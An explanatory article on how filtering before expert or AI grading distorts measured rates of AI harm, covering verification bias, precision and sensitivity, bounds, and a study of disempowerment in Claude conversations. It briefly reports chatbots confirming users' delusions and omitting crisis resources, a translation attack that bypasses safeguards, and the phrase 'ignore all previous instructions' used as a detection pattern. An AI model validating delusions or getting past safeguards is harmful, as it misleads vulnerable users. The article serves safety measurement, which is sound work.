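# How filtering before expert grading distorts measured rates of AI harm

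## What a filter before expert grading does to a harm count

Filtering before expert grading is a common way to measure how often artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or assist harm. An evaluator starts with a large body of material, such as a month of chatbot conversations, and runs an inexpensive automatic filter that discards most of it. A careful grader, either a human expert or a strong AI model, then reads and judges each remaining item. The evaluator publishes the number of items judged harmful, usually as a percentage.

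Filtering before expert grading works well for collecting examples of bad behavior, since missing one matters little. Measuring a rate is harder because even a careful grader can judge only the items that pass the filter. The published percentage therefore depends on the filter as well as on the AI system under study.

### The two stages

The process begins with a population of items, each of which may be a whole conversation, a single message, a model's response, a news report or a tester's attempt to break a model's safeguards. The harm rate, which many authors call the prevalence, is the share of that population that truly meets a stated definition of harm.

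The filter gives every item a label or a score. If it gives a score, the evaluator sets a threshold. Items above the threshold are flagged and go to the grader, and items below it are discarded unread. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two-stage detectors of this kind to catch attempts to obtain bioweapons instructions. To keep their comparison of detectors simple, they counted every input that did not reach the second stage as harmless. An evaluator who divides the confirmed cases by the whole population makes the same assumption, whether or not the write-up mentions it.

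The simplest filter is a keyword query or lexicon, a list of words and text patterns. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million user messages for hostility towards chatbots, using patterns for second-person insults, threats and phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Moderation classifiers are models trained to recognize categories of objectionable content. Zeng and colleagues' data came with labels from OpenAI's classifier, which gives a score and a yes-or-no verdict in eleven categories, including harassment and self-harm. Other evaluators filter with a small language model that is given a written instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of online posts for incidents of AI deception, used keywords first and then a low-cost model told to keep borderline posts.

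Filters that seem to target the same harm can flag quite different items. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the lexicon flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate, but only 3,240 messages were in both sets. The lexicon picked up non-toxic coercive phrases, while the classifier picked up messages that asked the chatbot for racist jokes and other toxic material rather than directing such material at it.

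Some evaluators stack several filters. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. It used a small open model first, then the mid-sized GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6, and ended with 1,047 candidates. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), small models cut 43,851 conversations with AI companions to 8,666, and after further automatic voting a person read 2,295. Both projects were assembling test sets, not estimating how common the behavior is. A rate estimated from such a stack would have to account for the harmful items lost at every stage. If three filters each keep 90% of the harmful items that reach them, only 73% remain after the third.

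### Why evaluators filter

Most of these harms are rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a strong model grade a sample of real ChatGPT responses directly. For GPT-5.4, they measured 3.7 responses per 100,000 with disallowed self-harm content and 110.2 with disallowed sexual content. Fabricated facts, the most frequent problem they tracked, appeared in 322.3 per 100,000. At the self-harm rate, a person reading responses at random would find about one case in every 27,000, so small samples are nearly useless for the rarest categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that even with 100,000 conversations, a harm needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

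Expert grading is also slow and expensive. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation of mental-health dialogue, made about 125,000 calls to AI models, but its largest cost was 218 hours of human evaluation. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a grading checklist cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when a model did. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) reports that teams at online platforms seldom ran prevalence studies because human review was expensive and slow.

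A strong model costs less than a human grader but can still be too expensive to run on every query. Huang and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to run a frontier model over WildChat's 3.2 million queries, even to check for a single type of violation. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own safety grader, a reasoning model that applies written policies. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using smaller, faster classifiers to select the content this grader assesses.

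The saving is easy to work out. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost per item as

cost of filter + *f* × cost of grader,

where *f* is the fraction of harmless items that pass the filter. They leave harmful items out of the sum because they assume that such items make up a negligible part of real traffic. If the filter costs 1% as much as the grader and lets through 2% of harmless items, the whole pipeline costs about 3% of what grading everything would.

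Privacy is a separate reason to limit human reading, since users tell chatbots sensitive things. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Anthropic system for summarizing usage without people reading raw conversations, adds that the work can distress reviewers and that millions of messages a day are too many for any human team. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI's researchers also ran automatic classifiers without human review in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). If a rule bars people from reading conversations, it also bars them from reading the ones the filter discarded, so any check on the filter has to rely on another model.

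### A worked example

Suppose 200 of an evaluator's 100,000 conversations are harmful, but the evaluator does not know that number. The filter catches 70% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. This sorts the conversations as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 140 | 1,996 | 2,136 |
| Discarded | 60 | 97,804 | 97,864 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

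Four measures describe this table:

- The **harm rate** is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful items that the filter catches: 140 out of 200, or 70%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags: 1,996 out of 99,800, or 2%. Some authors give the specificity instead, which is one minus this, here 98%.
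- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 140 out of 2,136, or 6.6%.

Graders have a sensitivity and a false positive rate as well, but the grader in this example is perfect.

The low precision surprises many people, given a filter that handles 98% of harmless conversations correctly. It follows from the numbers on each side. There are 499 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so a small fraction of the harmless ones still outnumbers most of the harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In general, for a harm rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*,

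precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision therefore depends on both the filter and the population it is applied to. If 20% of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 90%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether AI judges can detect hidden manipulation in model outputs, found this effect in practice. In one category, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 99% on a test set where half the items were manipulative. By the formula above, those figures imply a precision of only about 19% where 5% of items are manipulative. Real traffic is rarely balanced, so a filter's precision on a balanced test set rarely applies to it.

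The filter still suits its purpose. A grader would expect to find two harmful conversations among 1,000 chosen at random and about 66 among 1,000 flagged ones.

### Three figures from the same data

The perfect grader now reads all 2,136 flagged conversations, confirms 140 as harmful and rejects the other 1,996. The evaluator can report that 0.14% of all conversations were harmful (140 out of 100,000) or that 6.6% of flagged conversations were (140 out of 2,136). Neither result shows the true harm rate, which is 0.2%. The two figures differ by a factor of 47 even though they count the same 140 harmful conversations.

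The 6.6% is the filter's precision, and it changes when the evaluator adjusts the filter, even if the conversations stay the same. Suppose the evaluator lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The grader then reads 10,160 conversations and confirms 180 as harmful. Confirmed harms rise from 0.14% to 0.18% of all conversations, which is closer to the true rate, but fall from 6.6% to 1.8% of flagged conversations. A reader who saw only the drop from 6.6% to 1.8% might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become much safer.

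Published work contains gaps of this size. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) found three conversations about self-harm in which a mental-health chatbot failed to offer crisis resources. Those three are 0.38% of the 800 conversations their automatic judge had flagged, but 0.015% of the 20,000 they had sampled.

The unit of counting also changes the figure, with or without a filter. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are compatible because an affected user also sends many ordinary messages. Zeng and colleagues found that at least one of their two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages but 6.82% of conversations, since a single flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. A harm rate should therefore be reported with whether its denominator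 is users, conversations or messages, and whether it includes all of them or only the flagged ones.

Stating the denominator doesn't correct for the 60 harmful conversations the filter discarded, and the evaluator can't tell from the flagged conversations alone how many were missed. A different population of 100,000 could contain 1,400 harmful conversations, and a much weaker filter could catch only 10% of them while still wrongly flagging about 2% of the harmless ones. This filter would also flag 140 harmful and 1,996 harmless conversations. The grader would read the same number of conversations and again confirm 140 as harmful, so the evaluator would publish the same 0.14% harm rate, although the true rate is 1.4%.

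Precision is 6.6% in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. It is also easier to measure than sensitivity, because the grader has already read every item it requires, whereas measuring sensitivity means finding harmful items that the filter missed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares a ranking of security risks with a large collection of reported incidents, used 323 hand-checked classifications to estimate precision, but a reviewer had to judge 1,200 incidents to estimate sensitivity. If a study reports high precision but not sensitivity, readers know that its confirmed cases are mostly real but cannot judge how many others there were. Estimating that number requires checking the discarded items, for instance by grading a random sample of them. Even a small check can matter. Zeng and colleagues examined 29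 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged and found that four were misses.

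## When the reported rate comes out wrong, and in which direction

The errors of a filter and a grader push the reported harm rate in opposite directions. Misses lower it, because a harmful item counts only if the filter flags it and the grader then confirms it. False alarms raise it, because a harmless item counts if the filter flags it and the grader wrongly confirms it. Adding the two kinds of count gives the reported rate:

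reported rate = (true rate × filter sensitivity × grader sensitivity) + (harmless share × filter false positive rate × grader false positive rate).

If *p* is the true rate, the harmless share is 1 − *p*. The grader's sensitivity and false positive rate apply only to flagged items, since the grader sees no others. If *S* is the product of the filter's and grader's sensitivities and *F* is the product of their false positive rates, the reported rate is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

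A perfect grader rejects every harmless item, so *F* is zero and only *pS* remains. In the example of 100,000 conversations, the reported rate is 0.2% × 70% = 0.14%. The filter's false positives add to the grader's workload but not to the rate. With a perfect grader, a filter can therefore only lower the reported rate, which equals the true rate multiplied by the filter's sensitivity.

Filtering before grading can make the reported rate much too low. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares an AI grader with a detector that looks for fixed strings of text in the responses of five models. The string detector labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. If it had been used as a first-stage filter, the responses it missed would never have reached a grader.

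### When the grader makes mistakes

Now suppose the grader still recognizes every harmful conversation but also labels 1% of the harmless ones it reads as harmful. The evaluator could have this grader read every conversation or only the flagged ones.

| | Grader alone | Filter, then grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations confirmed | 200 | 140 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly confirmed | 998 | 20 |
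| Total reported | 1,198 | 160 |
| Reported rate | 1.2% | 0.16% |

The true rate is 0.2%. Without the filter, the estimate is six times the true rate, and with the filter it is a fifth too low. Removing a filter can therefore make an estimate less accurate, even though the grader then reads every harmful conversation. The filter loses 60 harmful conversations, but it also removes almost 98,000 harmless ones, about 980 of which the grader would have wrongly confirmed as harmful.

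Whether a pipeline overstates or understates harm depends on the true rate as well as on the error rates. The reported rate is too high whenever *p* is below

*F* / (1 − *S* + *F*),

and too low whenever *p* is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this threshold for a single AI grader. If such a grader misses 10% of the items it should mark and wrongly marks 30% of the others, it overstates any true rate below 75%.

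The threshold for the filtered pipeline in the table is about 0.067%. The pipeline understates a harm that occurs in 0.2% of conversations, but it would overstate one that is rarer than the threshold. For example, if the true rate were 3.7 per 100,000 responses, which is GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm content, the pipeline would report about 23 per 100,000, and nearly all of those would be false alarms.

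At the threshold itself, misses and false alarms cancel, so the reported rate is correct even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give a medical example with a sensitivity of 70%, a false positive rate of 10% and a disease that affects 25% of patients. The observed rate is also 25%, because the count misses 30% of the sick patients and includes an equal number of healthy ones.

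The table is also based on the assumption that the grader's false positive rate is 1% on flagged conversations, the same as on all conversations. That assumption favors the filter. A filter flags harmless conversations because they resemble harmful ones, and that resemblance may also mislead the grader. In the worst case, all 998 of the grader's potential false alarms would be among the 1,996 harmless conversations that the filter flags. The grader would then wrongly confirm half of them, and the reported rate would be 1.14%, hardly better than with the grader alone. If the grader wrongly confirms about 3% of flagged harmless conversations, the false alarms offset the 60 misses. Above 3%, the reported rate is too high.

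There is some evidence that filters and AI graders share mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for AI models that take audio input, compares an AI grader's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses. The grader wrongly marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. A keyword filter would probably flag many of those responses too, because it also reacts to the subject. An evaluator using a filter should therefore measure the grader's false positive rate on flagged items, because a general test set may understate it.

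Other AI graders err mostly by missing harm. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether model responses respect human rights, three of the graders missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. Fanar, an Arabic language model, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one set of instructions and about 20 under another. Adding worked examples to the instructions cut the ratio to about 5 to 1. Another grader's safety filter blocked it from judging some responses, and a disproportionate share of those were violations. Dropping such responses or counting them as acceptable lowers the reported rate.

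These ratios come from test sets, and they can reverse in real traffic, where a harm may be rare. For example, a grader might miss 20% of harmful items and wrongly confirm 1% of harmless ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, its misses would outnumber its false alarms by 20 to 1. On the 100,000 conversations, it would miss 40 harmful ones and wrongly confirm 998 harmless ones, so it would greatly overstate the rate of harm despite looking too lenient on the test set.

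### When comparisons survive

Many evaluators care less about the exact rate than about whether one chatbot is safer than another. That comparison can be right even if both reported rates are wrong. If the grader adds no false positives and the pipeline's sensitivity is the same for both chatbots, the sensitivity cancels in the ratio of their rates. For example, at 70% sensitivity, true rates of 0.4% and 0.2% are reported as 0.28% and 0.14%, and the first is still twice the second.

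False positives spoil the ratio even when they are equally common for both chatbots, because they add a similar amount to each rate. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for the result. If the true ratio is *R* and the lower of the two true rates is *p*, then

observed ratio = *R* + (1 − *R*) / (*p*(*S*/*F* − 1) + 1).

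The added term moves the ratio toward 1, especially when the harm is rare. The table below shows this effect for two chatbots, using the grader with the 1% false positive rate.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True rate | 0.40% | 0.20% | 2.00 | 0.20 points |
| Grader alone | 1.40% | 1.20% | 1.17 | 0.20 points |
| Filter, then grader | 0.30% | 0.16% | 1.87 | 0.14 points |

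With the grader alone, chatbot A appears only 17% worse than chatbot B, but the difference in percentage points is almost right. Adding the filter brings the ratio close to its true value but shrinks the difference by 30%, because the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by *S* − *F*. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether the evaluator needs the ratio or the difference.

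Measurements of common outcomes are also distorted. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, which covers studies that join medical databases, gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured ratio between the two rates is 1.46 instead of 2.

In all these cases the worse chatbot still looks worse, because the pipeline has the same error rates for both. If sensitivity differs between the chatbots, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 0.2% of chatbot A's conversations are harmful and the pipeline catches 70% of them, while 0.15% of chatbot B's are harmful and it catches 95%. With no false positives, the evaluator reports 0.14% for A and 0.1425% for B, so the safer chatbot looks slightly worse. This happens whenever the ratio of the sensitivity for B to the sensitivity for A (here 1.36)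 is larger than the ratio of A's true rate to B's (here 1.33).

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* compares these problems in simulations. When sensitivity was imperfect but equal in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, and there were no false positives, the estimated effect was off by only 1% to 3%. When sensitivity was 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other, the estimate was off by 9% or 4%, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity. Whenever the false positive rate was 1%, the estimate was off by between 8% and 38%.

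Equal error rates are also hard to establish. Goldstein and colleagues point out that validation studies are usually small, so error rates that look equal may still differ. They consider unequal error rates the most defensible default assumption. Evidence from AI graders supports that caution.

#### Models

Chatbots differ in how they write, and writing style alone can change a grader's sensitivity. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took responses with known human labels and had a model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses almost the same labels as the originals. The grader released with HarmBench, a collection of safety tests, missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of the harmful stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard's fell from 4% to 2%.

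The HarmBench grader's sensitivity dropped from 88% to 64%, but each test had only 50 harmful responses, so the drop amounts to 12 extra misses. Still, a drop of that size would make a chatbot that tells stories look 27% less harmful than an equally harmful one that writes plainly.

A grader's false positive rate can also differ between the models it grades. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used an AI grader to check four models' answers to clinical questions for unsafe overconfidence. Physicians in a blinded review found that the grader caught every unsafe answer but also marked 45% of the acceptable ones as unsafe. If those error rates held for every model, the grader would have marked at least 45% of each model's answers as unsafe. It marked 80.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 12.0% for Grok 4.3, so its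 false positive rate on Grok's answers must have been far below 45%. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the grader.

Afrasyab also tested a prompt that told the models to check whether they had enough evidence before answering. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 percentage points when scored by the original grader, but by 13.1 points, just over half as much, when scored by a grader from a different company.

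#### Months

Updating the filter or the grader can distort trends over time. For example, a more sensitive filter raises the reported rate even if the true rate stays the same. Keeping the same keyword list can also distort the trend, because users may adopt new slang that the list doesn't contain.

Small changes to a grader's instructions can affect the reported rate as much as a new filter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tests 12 versions of the instructions given to one AI grader. Across these versions, the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The average range across six models was 13.4 percentage points, most of it due to rewording that left structure and framing unchanged. An evaluator who reworded the instructions between two monthly reports could therefore report a large change in safety when the model had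 not changed. The range also differed between models, so a single new wording could change their ranking.

#### Languages

Many filters work better in English than in other languages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several moderation models flagged too little non-English text, which gave them high precision but very low sensitivity.

*CultureGuard* (2025) reports how well filters detect harmful content in each language, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and sensitivity. One version of IBM's Granite Guardian scored 84 in English and 44 in Thai, whereas PolyGuard-Qwen scored 88 and 83. The size of the distortion therefore depends heavily on the choice of filter. But F1 cannot replace sensitivity in the bias formula, because it also changes with false positives.

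Replacing the filter with a strong grader may not remove the problem. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), AI models grading in 28 languages had difficulty with harm that depends on context, especially subtle bias and microaggressions. The same review describes an experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate of bypassed safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Harm may therefore be more common in the languages where filters are weakest. If the true rates were 0.2% in English and 0.4% in Thai, and the filter caught 80% of harmful conversations in English but 35% in Thai, the reported rate would be lower for Thai (0.14%) than for English (0.16%), even with a perfect grader.

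#### Severity levels

Blatant harm is usually easier to detect than subtle harm, so the confirmed cases tend to be more severe than harmful conversations overall. Suppose 40 of the 200 harmful conversations are severe and 160 are mild, and the filter catches 90% of the severe ones and 65% of the mild ones. It catches 36 severe and 104 mild conversations, again 140 in total. Severe cases are 20% of all harmful conversations but 26% of the confirmed ones.

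The mix of cases also affects measured trends. If the developer eliminated all the severe cases, the number of harmful conversations would fall by 20%, from 200 to 160, but the evaluator would measure a 26% fall, from 140 to 104. The filter and its sensitivity at each severity level would not change, but its overall sensitivity would drop from 70% to 65% because only the cases that are harder to detect would remain.

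Reporting each severity level separately helps, as long as sensitivity at each level stays the same. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar approach to AI graders in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Because a single pair of error rates mixes easy and hard items, they estimate separate error rates for groups of items sorted by the grader's confidence.

### Why measured sensitivity is often too high

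If the grader is perfect and the filter's sensitivity is known, dividing the reported rate by that sensitivity gives the true rate (0.14% / 0.7 = 0.2%). The Rogan–Gladen correction extends this to imperfect graders. But the sensitivity estimated from the graded items is usually wrong.

If the grader reads only flagged conversations, every harmful one it finds is one that the filter caught, so the filter's sensitivity appears to be 140 out of 140, or 100%. Suppose the evaluator then adds a random 5,000 discarded conversations, about three of which would be harmful. Pooling all the graded conversations gives a sensitivity of 140 out of 143, or 98%. This is still far too high, because the grader has read every flagged conversation but only one in 20 of the discarded ones. Dividing the measured rate of 0.14% by 98% gives 0.143%, which corrects almost none of the error.

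Begg and Greenes described this problem, known as verification bias, in medical testing in 1983. It arises when a test's result influences which patients receive the definitive examination. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that calculations based only on the examined patients overstate sensitivity and understate specificity. The blood test for prostate cancer is a typical case. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors recommend a biopsy only when the test result is above a certain level, so little is known about cancer in men below it.

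Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies. The practice that causes this bias continues in research on electronic health records, where an algorithm searches for patients with a disease and clinicians check its results. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) write in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* that investigators often review every flagged patient but few or none of the others. Many then leave out sensitivity or estimate it from a small convenience sample.

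Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which scales each group up to its full size before calculating sensitivity:

corrected sensitivity = *n*₁*a* / (*n*₁*a* + *n*₀*b*).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of flagged and discarded items, *a* is the share of graded flagged items that are harmful, and *b* is the share of graded discarded items that are harmful. In the example, three of the 5,000 graded discarded conversations were harmful, which gives an estimate of about 59 among all 97,864 discarded ones. The corrected sensitivity is 140 out of 199, or 70%.

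*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the formula to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom later had the definitive examination of their arteries.

| Scan result | Patients | Examined | Found to have disease |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the examined patients, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. Correction lowers sensitivity to 81.9% and raises specificity from 14% to 59%. Precision stays at 46% because it depends only on patients with positive scans.

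The corrected sensitivity is imprecise because it relies on only five known misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 93%. The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to examine was unrelated to who was ill. When Arifin and Yusof used a model without this assumption, the sensitivity fell to 71%. An evaluator of AI systems can satisfy the assumption by choosing at random which discarded items experts grade, but doctors can rarely choose patients at random for an invasive examination.

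No version of the formula works if the grader has read none of the discarded items, because *b* is then unknown. Day and colleagues' prostate cancer data come close to this. Only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, so any estimate of the cancers missed in that group depends on that one result.

Running a second filter does not solve the problem either. Suppose it finds 30 of the 60 harmful conversations that the first one missed. If the evaluator assumes that the 170 found by the two filters are all there are, the first filter's sensitivity appears to be 82% (140 of 170) instead of 70% (140 of 200). *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes the same error in screening trials that use two tests, where a case that both tests miss is left out of the calculation unless a doctor diagnoses it later.

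### What the data allow when nobody checks the discarded items

Even without grading any discarded conversations, the evaluator can work out the lowest and highest possible harm rates. If the grader makes no mistakes, at least 140 of the 100,000 conversations are harmful. If all 97,864 discarded conversations were harmful too, the total would be 98,004. The true rate therefore lies between 0.14% and 98.0%.

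The width of this range equals the share of items the filter discarded. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, encountered the same problem early in the pandemic, when testing had reached only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. They concluded that one could learn almost nothing about the infection rate in the whole population from the test results alone. Grading the flagged items more carefully would narrow the range only slightly, because in the example they are only 2.1% of the conversations, so uncertainty about them can widen the range by at most 2.1 percentage points.

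Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the discarded items. Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people, because doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or known contacts. The equivalent assumption for a filter is that harm is no more common among discarded items than among flagged ones, which is true of any filter that does at least as well as chance. Under this assumption, the highest possible rate falls from 98.0% to 6.6%, the filter's precision.

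A stronger assumption concerns how well the filter separates harmful from harmless items. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, expresses this as a ratio of odds. In the example, the filter flags 70 harmful conversations for every 30 it discards and 2 harmless ones for every 98 it discards, so the odds of a flag are about 114 times higher for a harmful conversation. The evaluator does not know this number but may be willing to assume that it is at least *k*. With a perfect grader, the highest possible harm rate is then

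*c*(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*(1 − *c*)) / (*k*(1 − *c*) + *c*),

where *q* is the share of items flagged and *c* is the share of flagged items confirmed as harmful. Setting *k* to 1 gives *c*, the same limit as Manski and Molinari's assumption.

An evaluator can also assume a minimum sensitivity and divide the reported rate by it. The table shows what each assumption achieves.

| Assumption | Possible harm rate |
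|---|---:|
| None | 0.14% to 98.0% |
| Harm is no more common among discarded items than among flagged ones | 0.14% to 6.6% |
| The odds of a flag are at least 10 times higher for harmful items | 0.14% to 0.82% |
| The filter catches at least half of harmful items | 0.14% to 0.28% |

The last range is narrow enough to be useful, but its assumption is the easiest to get wrong. The string detector that missed most unsafe responses would violate it. A sensitivity measured on a benchmark supports the assumption only if the filter has the same error rates on the evaluator's own data.

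Some assumptions narrow the range by determining the result in advance. Stoye raises this objection to Manski and Molinari's assumption that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong. Combined with their assumption about untested people, it meant that the highest possible infection rate could never fall below 40%, whatever the test results were. Similarly, if an evaluator guessed the share of discarded conversations that are harmful, the guess would largely determine the estimated rate, because discarded conversations are 98% of the total.

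The lower end of the range depends on the grader's false positive rate. The grader with the 1% false positive rate marked 160 flagged conversations as harmful, and 140 of them were. If the evaluator could not rule out a false positive rate of 7.5% on flagged conversations, all 160 might be false alarms, and the lower end of the range would be zero.

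## Studies of real chatbot conversations

Chatbot developers hold the largest records of how people use their products, and some publish harm rates drawn from them. Sharma and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Anthropic, wrote one of the most detailed of these studies. They described both stages of their pipeline and tested part of what the filter lost, so readers can estimate how far off the published rates may be.

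### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The study examines "disempowerment", in which a conversation with an AI system leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. It rates the potential for reality distortion as severe if, for instance, the chatbot confirms a delusional belief. In one group of such conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user.

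The study randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from a week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered them and passed 110,233 (7.35%) to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, for grading. Opus rated each of these conversations from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion (of beliefs, value judgments and actions) and for four "amplifying factors", such as the user's vulnerability.

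The published rates are Opus's counts divided by the size of the whole sample. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, had a rate of 0.076%, or roughly 1,140 conversations. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe value judgment distortion potential at about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential at 1 in 6,000.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval around 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. It doesn't account for mistakes by Haiku or Opus, which could easily matter more.

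The researchers also had Haiku discard some conversations on purpose. Most were irrelevant, such as purely technical work, but they told it to drop conversations with malicious users too, because they think a chatbot should not empower such people. This second rule is part of the definition of harm, so if Claude confirmed the delusions of a user who was planning to hurt someone, the conversation would not count.

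The study also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. Opus searched for these signs only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, so a case had to pass two earlier stages to be counted. It found rates of 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers regard these as likely lower bounds, since people may never return to a chat to express regret. Opus found no cases for value judgments, but the researchers had no real examples on which to test that classifier, so either such cases are rare or the classifier cannot recognize them.

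### What the filter lost

The study checked the filter by running both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This showed what Opus would have found in the conversations that Haiku discarded. Haiku discarded 11.70% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. It discarded a larger share of mild cases than of moderate and severe ones.

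Haiku also discarded 9.01% of conversations with a moderate or severe amplifying factor, and 12.07% of those with either a distortion or an amplifying factor. The 12.07% rate can be higher than the other two rates only if Haiku discarded a smaller share of the conversations with both than of those with only one.

The precision of the 11.70% figure depends on how many conversations qualified. If 5% of the 5,000 did, Haiku lost about 29 of 250 qualifying conversations, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 16%. There would be far fewer severe cases, so the estimated share of those lost would be much less precise.

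A larger problem is that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. Haiku discarded 78.4% of the rated conversations but about 93% of the main sample, so a rated conversation was about three times as likely to reach Opus. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. If the harmful ones among them are unusually blatant, Haiku probably discards more than 11.70% of harmful conversations in ordinary traffic. Applying the 11.70% figure to ordinary traffic assumes that the error rate is the same in both populations, which the study does not test.

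The check also used Opus's ratings as the correct answers, so 11.70% is the share of Opus's findings that Haiku dropped. It doesn't count harmful conversations that both models missed. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, and Claude models also wrote the replies they were judging, so the two may well miss some of the same harms.

Human labels were available only for testing the grader, and only for 50 conversations. To choose these, the researchers ran an early version of their classifiers on rated conversations, kept the English ones and selected from them by predicted severity, with extra cases from the severe end. One person then rated each conversation on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. This sample is good for testing whether a person agrees when the model classifies harm as severe, but much weaker for finding harm that the early classifiers missed. The same problem is known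 in medical testing as verification bias.

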